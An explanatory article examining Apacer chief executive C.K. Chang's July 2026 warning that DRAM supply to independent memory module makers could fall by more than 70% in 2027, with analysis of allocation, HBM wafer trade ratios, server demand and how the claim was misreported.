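# Apacer's warning that DRAM supply to memory module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027

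## How DRAM chips reach module makers

In July 2026 C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese company Apacer, said that the big DRAM manufacturers might deliver only about 30% as much to independent memory module makers like Apacer in 2027 as in 2026. DRAM is the fast working memory in computers, phones and servers. His remark, reported in Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*, concerns only sales to these module makers, not the world's total output of DRAM.

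### Chips, wafers and modules

DRAM holds the programs and data that a processor is using, and it loses them when the power goes off. A DRAM chip has billions of cells, each of which stores one bit as a small electric charge. Manufacturers build the cells on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and cut each wafer into hundreds of chips. A factory can process a limited number of wafers a month, and a new factory takes years to build.

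Wafers limit how much memory can be produced, but the supply that reaches customers is usually measured in bits shipped, known as bit supply. Counting chips, wafers or dollars is misleading because chips differ in capacity, a wafer yields more bits of one product than of another, and prices can nearly double in a quarter. Chang's 30% refers to quantity, so sales figures in dollars cannot be used to test it directly.

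A memory module is a small circuit board that carries several DRAM chips and plugs into a computer. For example, eight 16-gigabit chips make a 16-gigabyte module for a PC. Module makers such as Apacer, Adata, Team Group and Kingston buy the chips, mount them on boards, and test and sell the modules. They have no DRAM factories, so they cannot make their own chips when a supplier withholds them. Most module makers also sell solid-state drives, which store data on NAND flash chips. Unlike DRAM, NAND keeps its contents without power, and it has its own supply and prices.

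DRAM comes in several types. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data very fast. According to S&P Global, HBM made up 3% of the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in 2019, and analysts projected 42% for 2025. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, and its predecessor, DDR4, is still common in older PCs and industrial machines. DDR4 also has a lasting use in storage servers, which is why TrendForce's *2Q25 Revenue Ranking among Server DRAM Suppliers* describes it as a "long-tail product". LPDDR is a low-power type for phones and thin laptops.

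Server memory is conventional DRAM, chiefly DDR5 modules called RDIMMs. An RDIMM has an extra chip that relays signals to the memory chips, which lets a server hold far more memory than a PC can. Its memory chips follow the same DDR5 standard as those in a desktop computer, so a data center's order for server modules competes with a module maker's order for PC memory, even when no HBM is involved.

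AI demand now extends well beyond HBM. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, traces the change to when AI companies' spending spread from training models to running them for users. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which run very large data centers, had been buying HBM, LPDDR5X (a recent version of LPDDR) and the largest RDIMMs. They then began equipping ordinary servers too, and bought RDIMMs of many sizes.

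### From the factory to the buyer

Three chip makers dominate DRAM manufacturing. Samsung took 39.4% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 24.9% and Micron 23.3%, according to TrendForce figures in Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Smaller Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers account for most of the remaining 12%.

Much of the big three's output never passes through an independent module maker. HBM goes to designers of AI processors, chiefly Nvidia. PC makers, phone makers and cloud providers buy directly from the chip makers. TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025) attributes the upturn in prices in mid-2025 to orders from these three groups. The chip makers also build modules themselves, especially for servers. Micron had long sold modules to consumers under its Crucial brand, but decided in late 2025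 to leave that market.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that the big cloud providers' capital spending will roughly double in 2026 and that 47% of it will go to DRAM and NAND.

Independent module makers sell to a more scattered set of customers: people who build or upgrade their own PCs, small computer brands, and manufacturers of industrial equipment, who may need the same module for many years. Some also serve large PC makers and data centers. Module makers do not depend wholly on the big three for chips. The Chinese module maker Ramaxel builds server modules with Chinese chips, and TrendForce (2025) found that some module makers had turned to cheap "reball" chips, which are salvaged from used server modules and given new solder contacts. If the big three cut deliveries, the amount module makers can sell would therefore fall by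 somewhat less, at least while other sources and existing stocks last.

### Contract prices, spot prices and allocation

DRAM is sold mainly at contract prices, which chip makers and large buyers negotiate for a month or a quarter, and spot prices, which traders and smaller buyers pay from day to day. The two don't always move together. In early September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that contract prices for server memory were rising on strong demand. In the spot market that week, DDR4 sellers were asking for higher prices, but few buyers would pay them, and DDR5 trading was quiet.

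A contract price sets what a buyer pays this quarter, but how many chips the buyer gets next year depends on allocation, the share of its output that a chip maker assigns to a customer or group of customers. Allocation can matter more than price in a shortage, though it hardly matters in a glut, when anyone can buy more. Some buyers protect themselves with a long-term agreement, a contract that reserves chips for a year or more, often in exchange for prepayment or agreed price terms.

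A module maker without such an agreement faces both risks. The price risk was severe in the first quarter of 2026, when TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 90–95% from the previous quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Micron’s Market Share Climbs* (2025) reports that cloud providers were fairly relaxed about cost and raised their offers, which forced other buyers to do the same to secure supply.

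A module maker can withstand higher chip prices if its customers accept the increase, and it makes an extra profit on any stock it bought earlier at the old price. It has no similar remedy if chips never arrive, so Chang ranked getting no supply as a greater danger than overpaying. Holding stock is also risky, because a sudden fall in prices would leave the company with modules worth less than it paid for the chips in them.

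### The size of the module business

In September 2026, TrendForce published its annual ranking of independent module makers for 2025, which 蘇 (2026) reported in *AI搶DRAM！模組市場營收狂飆59% Kingston 穩坐龍頭* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Module makers' DRAM revenue rose 59% to $21.2 billion, after growing 7% in 2024. The American company Kingston took 62% of it, or about $13 billion. The top five companies had 77% and the top nine 81%.

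| Rank in 2025 | Module maker | Growth in DRAM revenue | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kingston | 48% | Distributors and retail |
| 2 | Adata | 82% | Broad; expanding in small and mid-sized server modules |
| 3 | Ramaxel | 153% | PC makers and cloud providers |
| 4 | Kimtigo | 20% | Chinese consumer, industrial and business buyers |
| 5 | Team Group | – | DDR5 for North American distributors and retail |
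| 6 | Patriot Memory | 89% | Consumer, gaming and industrial |
| 7 | Innodisk | 132% | Industrial |
| 8 | Apacer | 96% | Industrial |
| 9 | AGI | 26% | Consumer retail under its own brand |

The companies in sixth to ninth place together hold only about 4% of the market, so Apacer must have roughly 1%, or some $200 million in sales. Chang therefore speaks for a small buyer with industrial customers. Kingston buys far more chips, and TrendForce says Adata gets a relatively stable supply by cooperating with the chip makers. An overall cut in supply to module makers may not affect them all equally.

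The 59% rise in revenue reflects higher prices as well as larger shipments. Both rose in the second half of 2025, and the companies with old stock gained most from the price increases. 蘇 reports that Kingston had built up ample stock during 2024 and 2025 and sold it briskly once prices strengthened, and that cheap stock from earlier in the cycle was key to Adata's profits.

The chip makers' total DRAM revenue in 2025 was about $154 billion, the sum of TrendForce's four quarterly figures: $27.0 billion in *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025), then $31.6 billion, $41.4 billion and $53.6 billion. I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* gives a higher TrendForce estimate of $165.7 billion. The module makers' sales equal 14% of the first total or 13% of the second.

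That percentage is only a rough guide to module makers' share of the bits. The $21.2 billion is what their customers paid, so it includes the cost of boards and assembly, the module makers' margin and any gain on old stock. Chip makers received less than that for the same memory, so the percentage overstates the share. But the $154 billion includes HBM, which module makers do not buy and which costs much more per bit than conventional DRAM, and including it understates their share.

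As a hypothetical example, suppose that HBM brought in 20% of DRAM revenue but made up only 5% of the bits, and that module makers paid the same price per bit as other buyers of conventional DRAM. If their sales equal 14% of total DRAM revenue and include no markup, they handle 14/80 of the conventional DRAM, or about 17% of all bits. If a quarter of their sales is markup, the share drops to between 12% and 13%. The true figure could lie outside that range because module makers sold some DRAM in 2025 that they had bought in 2024. TrendForce's method adds some uncertainty too. Its ranking covers modules that a company makes for other brands as well as its own, and its revenue figures are estimates, according to notes from Kingston's announcement reproduced in *连续23年领跑 金士顿稳居2025年内存模组供应商排行榜榜首* (辛, 2026).

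If the channel takes roughly an eighth or a sixth of all bits, a 70% cut to it would free about a tenth of world supply for other buyers. Total DRAM output could stay level or even grow despite such a cut.

The dollar figures for 2025 are already far out of date. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue reached $154.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, although the number of bits shipped grew only modestly that quarter. Revenue rose to more than $192 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Module makers' sales have also grown. Han's *ADATA revenue tops 2025 full-year total as memory supercycle gains pace* (2026) puts Adata's revenue from all products at NT$64.27 billion in the first half of 2026, against NT$53.04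 billion in all of 2025. Because revenue can grow much faster than shipments, a module maker can post record sales in a year when it receives fewer chips.

### How the shortage arose

The shortage grew out of a glut in 2022 and 2023, when demand for PCs and phones slumped and chip makers cut production to stop prices from falling. The market recovered in 2024, and TrendForce found that most module makers' revenue grew that year. As demand returned, chip makers shifted capacity toward server DDR5 and HBM, which needs more wafer capacity per bit than conventional DRAM. Memory was still easy to get in early 2025, and contract prices fell in the first quarter. In the second quarter, some module makers stocked up on DDR4 because chip makers planned to stop making it and PC makers were rushing to build machines ahead of American tariffs. Supply tightened in the second half of the year, when cloud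 providers in North America and China bought much more server memory to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. This left fewer chips for PCs and consumer goods. By late November the chip makers' own stocks were almost gone, and prices surged through the winter. In July 2026, the month of Chang's warning, TrendForce (2026) expected contract prices to rise by a further 13–18% in the third quarter, a slower increase that it attributed to weaker consumer demand and already high prices.

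## What Apacer's chief executive said in July 2026

C.K. Chang gave the warning at Apacer's investor conference on July 24, 2026, and in interviews with reporters afterwards. A drop in module makers' supply to 30% of its previous level is a fall of 70%, though Tom's Hardware put it at "more than 70%" in its headline.

### Where the figure came from

Tom's Hardware paraphrases Chang's 30% figure rather than quoting him. Some of his phrases from that day appear in *宇瞻：AI驅動記憶體進入超級週期 缺貨至2027年中* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency that gives no percentage. Chang said that AI infrastructure had pushed memory into a "super cycle" of structural shortage, that prices had further to rise, and that both DRAM and NAND would be 缺很大, roughly "very short", in the second half of 2026.

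东方财富网's *AI挤占DRAM颗粒供应 又一模组厂预警“无货可卖”风险* (2026), which carries a July 27 report from the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, gives the basis for the claim but again no number. Apacer said the DRAM available to module makers would keep falling, based on the chip makers' supply plans. Almost all of the big three's new capacity was going to HBM, server DDR5 and LPDDR5X. *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%* (Han, 2026) put the 70% figure in its headline the next day.

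Apacer's forecast that supply will fall is based on the chip makers' plans, as Apacer understood them. The figure of more than 70% is probably Chang's own estimate, since Tom's Hardware calls it a projection and names no chip maker, contract or document as its source.

Chang could well have had new information. On August 4, DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) cited industry sources saying that the chip makers had recently finished negotiating how to allocate all of their 2027 capacity, and that the big three had sold out of both DRAM and HBM. If those talks were over or nearly over by July 24, Apacer knew roughly how much it would get.

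Apacer would have known much less about Kingston's or Adata's supply than about its own. It has only about 1% of the module market, and *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027* (Han, 2026) describes long-term supply relationships with only two manufacturers, Samsung and the smaller Taiwanese company Nanya. A figure for all module makers must therefore be partly extrapolation or hearsay from suppliers. Apacer's own position may also be worse than average, because its industrial customers still need a lot of DDR4 and the three largest DRAM manufacturers have stopped expanding production of it.

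The 30%, presented as a full-year figure, also does not fit easily with the rest of Chang's forecast. Chang expected severe shortages until at least the middle of 2027, and Apacer would not commit to a forecast for the second half. If module makers received equal amounts in each half of 2026, and supply returned to that level in the second half of 2027, the 2027 total would be at least 50% of 2026's, even with no deliveries before July. For the total to be 30%, second-half deliveries could be no more than 60% of the 2026 rate. Either Chang was assuming little recovery in late 2027, or the figure describes the worst months rather than the whole year.

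### How the claim changed in retelling

Han's headline mentions "DRAM supply" but not module makers, so someone who read only the headline would take it to mean all DRAM. On July 30, a Chinese financial news service made that larger claim explicitly. The headline of 财联社's *又一家大厂警告！宇瞻科技CEO称明年全球DRAM供应量将下降70%* (2026) puts the fall in global DRAM supply at 70% and calls Apacer a big manufacturer. The text narrows the claim to global conventional DRAM. It also uses a different baseline from Tom's Hardware, giving 30% of this year's target capacity instead of 30% of the amount supplied.

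Other outlets changed what the 70% refers to. TweakTown's *Memory supply could plummet 70% as AI's endless hunger devours global production* applies it to memory supply in general, although its example is correctly about companies such as Apacer, which might get 30 million chips instead of 100 million. Outlook Respawn's *AI Memory Demand Could Cut Consumer Supply by 70% in 2027* (2026) applies it to consumer supply, but many consumers get their memory inside phones and PCs whose makers buy directly from the chip makers. Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* applies it to "commodity DRAM", another name for conventional DRAM, but cautions that the figure may refer to certain sales channels and not to all the bits produced.

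A 70% cut in supply to module makers would shift only about a tenth of the world's DRAM to other buyers. If the warning instead meant a 70% cut in global supply, chip makers would have to leave most of their factories idle at a time of record revenue.

财联社 and Digital Citizen both cite an industry forecast that contradicts their own version, in which the supply of DRAM other than HBM grows by about 15% a year in 2027 and 2028. If that forecast is right, the supply of conventional DRAM cannot fall by 70%, but module makers' share of it still could shrink enough to cut their supply by that much. For example, if module makers get 15 of 100 units of conventional DRAM in 2026, a 70% fall would leave them with 4.5 of 115 units in 2027. Other buyers would get 110.5 units, up from 85. They would have to take 30% more in a single year, which is a steep increase but consistent with the growth in total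 supply.

The reports also conflict on whether Chang thinks the change is permanent. CNA reports that Chang spoke of a structural shortage, while Outlook Respawn reports that Chang stressed the shortage is an unusually tight cycle and does not come from a permanent structural change. CNA's account deserves more weight because it is a Taiwanese agency and published on the day of the conference, while Outlook Respawn is an Indian gaming site that published six days later and drew partly on DIGITIMES. The two accounts may differ little in substance, since a "super cycle" is still a cycle and Chang may have meant that the shortage has deep causes but will end.

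### The rest of the outlook

Chang expected prices to keep rising in the second half of 2026, but more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, he forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise about 30% in the third quarter and NAND prices more than 20%, with a further slowdown in the fourth. His DRAM forecast was well above TrendForce's 13–18%, though Tom's Hardware also mentions analysts who expected 40%. All of these increases are far below those of early 2026.

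The slowdown came from consumers, who were put off by high memory prices. 东方财富网 reports that some PC and phone brands had begun to buy less or postpone deliveries. Demand for servers, industrial computers and business storage stayed strong, and Chang estimated that about 60% of DRAM capacity now went to server-related uses. Chang thought RDIMMs, the memory modules used in servers, had the most room for further price increases. Chang did not expect Chinese manufacturers to ease the shortage quickly, because demand within China already exceeded what they could make.

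High DDR5 prices were leading some equipment manufacturers to reconsider the cheaper DDR4, and Apacer expected demand for it to recover gradually. The company did not expect DDR4 prices to fall much, because little DDR4 was still in production. It said market conditions in the second half of 2027 would depend on how fast the chip makers expanded and whether AI demand held up.

Chang's earlier forecasts for the year were mostly about price. Han's *Apacer eyes 2-2.5x memory ASP rise to boost 2026 revenue and profit* reports that in March Chang predicted prices would not reverse in 2026 and average selling prices would be 2 to 2.5 times those of 2025. By June Chang had turned to capacity, saying that the big three's shift of production was irreversible, that DRAM and flash would stay short, and that the memory industry would keep making good profits at least through the first half of 2027. DIGITIMES's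 *DDR4缺口難解 宇瞻擬建多元供應、看好記憶體晴空萬里到2027* (2026) quotes Chang's phrase for this outlook, 晴空萬里 ("clear skies for ten thousand miles").

The June forecast emphasized DDR4 in particular. Chang said that 70–80% of networking applications worldwide still relied heavily on it, and that makers of telecommunications equipment, cars and drones also needed a steady supply. Moving to DDR5 would not solve the problem, because DDR5 was also expensive and scarce.

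The expected length of the shortage hardly changed between June and July, but the size of the cut to module makers and the fear of getting no chips at all were new. That would make sense if Apacer had learned more about its 2027 allocation in between, although this has not been reported. The cheerful tone of June can also be reconciled with the alarm of July, because a shortage is very profitable for a module maker as long as it has something to sell.

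### Apacer's results, stock and borrowing

Han reports in *Memory module maker Apacer beats full-year 2025 profit in first quarter* that Apacer had revenue of NT$7.04 billion (about $223 million) in the first quarter of 2026. Its gross profit was NT$3.47 billion, about 49% of revenue. Apacer made more profit that quarter than in all of 2025.

Net profit rose a further 45.7% in the second quarter to NT$2.7 billion (about $83.8 million), more than Apacer had earned in any previous full year, according to Han's *Apacer 2Q26 profit tops full-year record on memory shortage* (2026). First-half profit was nearly 20 times that of the first half of 2025. Apacer's quarterly revenue was also a record, and the rival module maker Transcend set records for both profit and revenue, according to CNA's *創見第2季獲利創新高每股賺27.7元 宇瞻20.93元* (2026).

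Apacer's inventory grew 48%, from NT$8.38 billion at the end of March to NT$12.4 billion ($383 million) at the end of June. The increase of about NT$4 billion was one and a half times the quarter's net profit. Chip prices rose so steeply that quarter that each newly bought chip cost far more than the one it replaced, so the number of chips Apacer held may have grown quite slowly.

The goods Apacer sold in the first quarter cost it about NT$3.57 billion, so its NT$12.4 billion inventory equals three and a half quarters of sales at that rate. If deliveries fell to 30% of normal and Apacer drew on stock for the other 70%, the inventory would last nearly five quarters. The real figure is certainly lower, because much of the inventory cost more per chip than the goods sold in the first quarter, and some of it is NAND. Even so, the inventory could carry Apacer through a good part of the shortage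 Chang predicted.

Apacer was arranging a five-year syndicated loan, in which several banks lend jointly under one agreement. It could borrow up to NT$4 billion (about $124 million) to buy extra chips whenever manufacturers offered them and for other needs. The limit equals about a third of the inventory Apacer already held. Apacer would have to repay whatever it borrowed even if memory prices collapsed.

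### Apacer's interest in a shortage

Apacer's warning of a 70% cut benefits the company whether or not it is right, because Apacer has $383 million of memory in its warehouses. Customers who expect a shortage order sooner and accept higher prices. Chang was also speaking to investors, and a forecast of prolonged scarcity makes a large, expensive inventory look prudent.

The usual reply is that Apacer was risking its own money on the forecast. It was buying at very high prices and preparing to borrow to buy more. If the market turned, writing down the June inventory by a little over a third would wipe out the entire first-half profit. Talk of shortage also hurts a company that still needs chips, because it encourages rival buyers to bid for the same supply. And Chang has not always predicted shortage. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Apacer*, a dated list of its reports on the company, shows that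 in July 2024 Chang expected the memory shortage at the time to end within months and price rises to ease. In February 2025 Chang expected prices to recover by the second quarter. Both forecasts were right about the direction of prices.

This is good evidence that Chang believed memory would stay scarce. It does not fully answer the objection, because the purchases also created the incentive. Apacer had already bought its June inventory by July 24, so it stood to gain if others came to share its view. The planned loan is somewhat better evidence because that commitment was still to come, but Apacer could borrow less than the limit.

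Apacer's purchases are also weak evidence for the 70% figure. The company would have had good reason to stock up if it expected a cut of 30%, or if it thought a 70% cut unlikely but ruinous. With a gross margin near 50%, it loses a lot of profit by running out of stock, while holding too much hurts only if prices fall. Chang's earlier forecasts don't support the figure either, because they concerned the direction of prices, not the quantity of chips that module makers would receive. DIGITIMES's *創見束崇萬再獲台灣企業領袖100強 記憶體缺貨漲價延續2027年底* (2026) reports that Transcend's chairman also passed on a warning from suppliers that 2027 could be tighter than 2026. That warning supports the direction of Chang's claim but doesn't include an estimate of the cut.

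## How HBM and server memory absorb DRAM capacity

Chang attributed the coming cut to HBM and server memory taking up the chip makers' capacity. People who expect a milder shortage accept this explanation but disagree about how much it will reduce supply. HBM and standard DRAM are made on the same production lines, as S&P Global noted in January 2026, so until new factories open, a chip maker can make more of one only by making less of the other.

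### Why a bit of HBM takes more silicon

HBM needs bigger dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer. Each DRAM die divides its memory cells into blocks called banks, and HBM gets its speed by running many banks at once. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, which covers an August 2026 talk by Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni. A die of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, can deliver 256 gigabytes of data a second, against about 8 for a DDR5 die. The wiring that carries the data and power takes up area that could otherwise hold memory cells, as do the through-silicon vias, metal-filled holes that connect the layers of the stack vertically.

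Chip makers lose more silicon after the wafer leaves the production line, when they grind the dies thin, select those that pass testing and bond them into a stack. Borecraft's *Samsung's P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), a blog post, includes these steps in the wafer cost of HBM. Stacking losses grow with height. If, for example, each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time and one bad layer ruins the stack, a 12-layer stack succeeds 89% of the time and a 16-layer stack 85%. Each failure wastes a dozen or more dies that had already passed testing.

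The base die at the bottom of an HBM stack passes data between the memory layers and the processor and adds nothing to the stack's capacity. It no longer has to be made on DRAM wafers. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in the factories where it produces processors for other companies, and these dies took up 50–60% of its capacity for 4-nanometre chips in August, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026). Micron's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* describes a logic base die that the company designs and manufactures itself.

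The industry sums up the area and the losses in a trade ratio, the number of conventional bits a chip maker gives up for each bit of HBM. Micron puts it at about three to one. Sreeramaneni said that this figure compares HBM3E with DDR5, that the ratio rises with every generation, and that Micron could not close the gap without giving up performance.

The ratio for HBM4 is between three and four. Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of Micron's June 2025 earnings call, puts it above three and moving towards four. A year later, Micron's Manish Bhatia still said only "more than three times" and that the ratio was increasing, according to S&P Global. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, gives the same range of three to four.

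Samsung expects the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to take up even more capacity. The company said on its October earnings call that their dies would be larger and need many more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Larger dies mean fewer bits per wafer. Extra wiring layers add processing steps, so the same equipment also finishes fewer wafers a month.

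### Moving 10 wafers out of 100

A hypothetical factory processes 100 DDR5 wafers a month, and one unit is the number of bits on one of those wafers. The factory then moves 10 of the 100 wafers to HBM.

| | All DDR5 | 10 wafers moved, ratio 3:1 | 10 wafers moved, ratio 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bits | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| HBM bits | 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Total bits | 100 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

Suppose a unit of HBM takes three times as much capacity to make as a unit of conventional DRAM. If a factory making 100 units of conventional DRAM shifts 10% of its capacity to HBM, it loses 10 of those units and gains 3.3 units of HBM. Its total output drops by 6.7%, even though it uses the same capacity as before.

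At a higher ratio, the factory must move more wafers to fill an HBM order. Ten units of HBM take 30 wafers at three to one and 40 at four to one. The ratio does not change how much conventional DRAM is lost for each wafer moved. 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, mixes up these two effects when suggesting that a rise in HBM's wafer share from 20% to 30% could squeeze conventional supply by two to three times that change. If the total number of wafers stays constant, conventional DRAM would go from 80 of every 100 wafers to 70, a fall of 12.5%.

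The example is close to what Samsung is planning. Industry estimates in 金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026) show Samsung's HBM production rising from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to about 250,000 in 2027. The research firm Omdia forecasts that Samsung can process 8.175 million DRAM wafers in 2026, or about 680,000 a month (Money Today, 2026). The extra 70,000 HBM wafers a month equal about a tenth of that capacity. Samsung is also expanding capacity, so its conventional DRAM output need not fall by a tenth.

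Each AI processor also carries more HBM than it used to. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), a release from TrendForce's memory price service, forecasts 384 gigabytes per processor for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra in 2027. If each gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer capacity of three gigabytes of DDR5, the same capacity could make 1,152 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 72 PC modules of 16 gigabytes each. Nvidia might settle for less HBM because, as TrendForce explained in August, choosing the number of layers in each stack means trading memory per processor against the number of processors it can ship. TrendForce still expected HBM bit shipments to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and to fall short of demand.

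How much module makers lose depends on how chip makers divide the remaining supply, as well as on how far the total falls. Suppose module makers receive 15 of every 100 units of conventional DRAM, and total conventional supply falls by 10 units. If chip makers spread the loss evenly, module makers lose 10%. If every other buyer keeps its full amount, module makers are left with 5 units, a cut of two thirds. A modest shift of wafers could therefore produce a cut close to Chang's figure, but only if total conventional supply shrank and chip makers supplied module makers last. The industry forecast is for non-HBM supply to grow by 15%.

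### What the published shares measure

In June 2026 DRAMeXchange published HBM's share of the chip makers' wafers and its share of bits. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Year-end | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

In TrendForce's figures for 2026, HBM takes 22% of DRAM wafers but supplies only 9% of bits, so conventional DRAM yields 2.9 times as many bits per wafer. That is slightly below Micron's ratio, but the shares are rounded, and TrendForce compares HBM with all conventional DRAM, including older types that yield fewer bits per wafer than DDR5.

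Samsung gives nearly the same wafer shares. Its executive vice president Kim Taewoo said in September that HBM would take almost 30% of the industry's wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%, according to Reuters reporting cited by 卜. Joseph Wu of the Taiwanese DRAM manufacturer Nanya expected HBM to make up nearly 10% of bit demand in 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported.

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites an estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Unlike Samsung's 20%, this figure is the cloud's use of fast memory converted into "equivalent wafer usage", and it includes GDDR7, a type made for graphics cards, as well as HBM.

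Chang estimates that about 60% of DRAM capacity now goes to server-related uses. This is much larger than HBM's share because it also covers conventional server memory. The reports that cite the estimate give no source for it beyond Chang, but TrendForce's numbers allow a rough check. If "capacity" means wafers and HBM uses 22% of them, conventional server memory must use another 38%, or almost half of all conventional wafers. Measured in bits, the data-center share would be about 53%, because HBM makes up a smaller share of bits than of wafers. These shares are high but possible. If Chang is right, phones, PCs, cars and industrial equipment must share the remaining 40% of wafers, and most of what module makers sell comes from that 40%.

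### Why servers need more DDR5 and LPDDR

Running AI models uses ordinary server memory as well as HBM. While a model answers a user, the system stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and these grow with the length of the conversation and the number of users. When they no longer fit in HBM, operators can move some of them to the slower but larger DDR5 or LPDDR memory attached to the server's main processor. AI agents also run programs and search databases on ordinary servers, which have no AI processor but are full of RDIMMs.

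DRAMeXchange expected in July that server shipments would grow faster in 2027 than the 17% of 2026, because of AI agents, continued spending by cloud providers and new processors from Intel and AMD. It also expected each server to hold more memory, partly through SOCAMM, a compact module that brings LPDDR into servers. Because the two increases multiply, servers would need about 40% more DRAM if shipments rose by 17% and each server carried 20% more memory.

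In June 2025 Micron was still the only company supplying LPDDR to data centers in volume, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Module makers sell little LPDDR, but it competes for wafers with the DDR5 they do sell.

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) found that chip makers were moving capacity toward server memory as well as HBM to meet this demand. It forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise by 58–63% in the second quarter, which, after a 90–95% rise in the first, would roughly triple prices in six months.

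### How DDR5 became more profitable than HBM

A wafer's revenue is the price per bit times the number of bits the chip maker can sell from it. At a trade ratio of three to one, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking.

HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, which gave it about one and a half times the revenue per wafer. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* predicted that DDR5 would become the more profitable product in 2026. By December, TrendForce expected HBM3E's price to fall to one to two times that of server DDR5 by the end of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Some chip makers had already begun to move capacity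 back to DDR5.

A wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 RDIMMs overtook a wafer of HBM in both revenue and profit in the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange. Samsung reported the same reversal in April, according to Digital Today, and attributed it to the timing of price talks. Chip makers negotiate HBM prices a year ahead and conventional DRAM prices every quarter. Nvidia had opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's December release. HBM delivered in early 2026 therefore sold on terms from before the shortage, while DDR5 prices nearly doubled in a single quarter.

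Tom's Hardware's August estimate that HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5 was already out of date. The same article lists a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at about $392, or $1.53 per gigabit, while Sean reports that TrendForce puts the average HBM price in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit. Shop prices include retailers' margins, which chip makers don't receive, but no plausible margin would bring the ratio back to five.

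High DDR5 prices then helped the chip makers negotiate HBM prices, because they could threaten to use the wafers for RDIMMs instead. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) describes the DDR5 surge as leverage for raising HBM4 prices. This seems to have worked. TrendForce expects HBM's average price to rise by 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit, and Samsung has sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). At $3.70, HBM matches DDR5's revenue per wafer if DDR5 sells for $1.23 per gigabit and a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM. If it yields four times as many, the matching DDR5 price is about $0.93. Whether HBM again earns more per wafer in 2027 depends on DDR5 contract prices. In April, Samsung expected the gap to narrow sharply but not to close.

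This evidence suggests that HBM alone does not explain the shortage. On TrendForce's figures, HBM's share of wafers rises by four percentage points over 2026, which takes about 5% of conventional wafers. That is small compared with a tripling of prices, although a small shortfall can raise DRAM prices sharply when buyers cannot do without it. Trade figures also show that the boom extended beyond HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026) reports that the value of South Korea's DRAM exports in April was 340% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 187% increase for HBM. The combined weight of memory exports from South Korea, China and Taiwan was nearly flat, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

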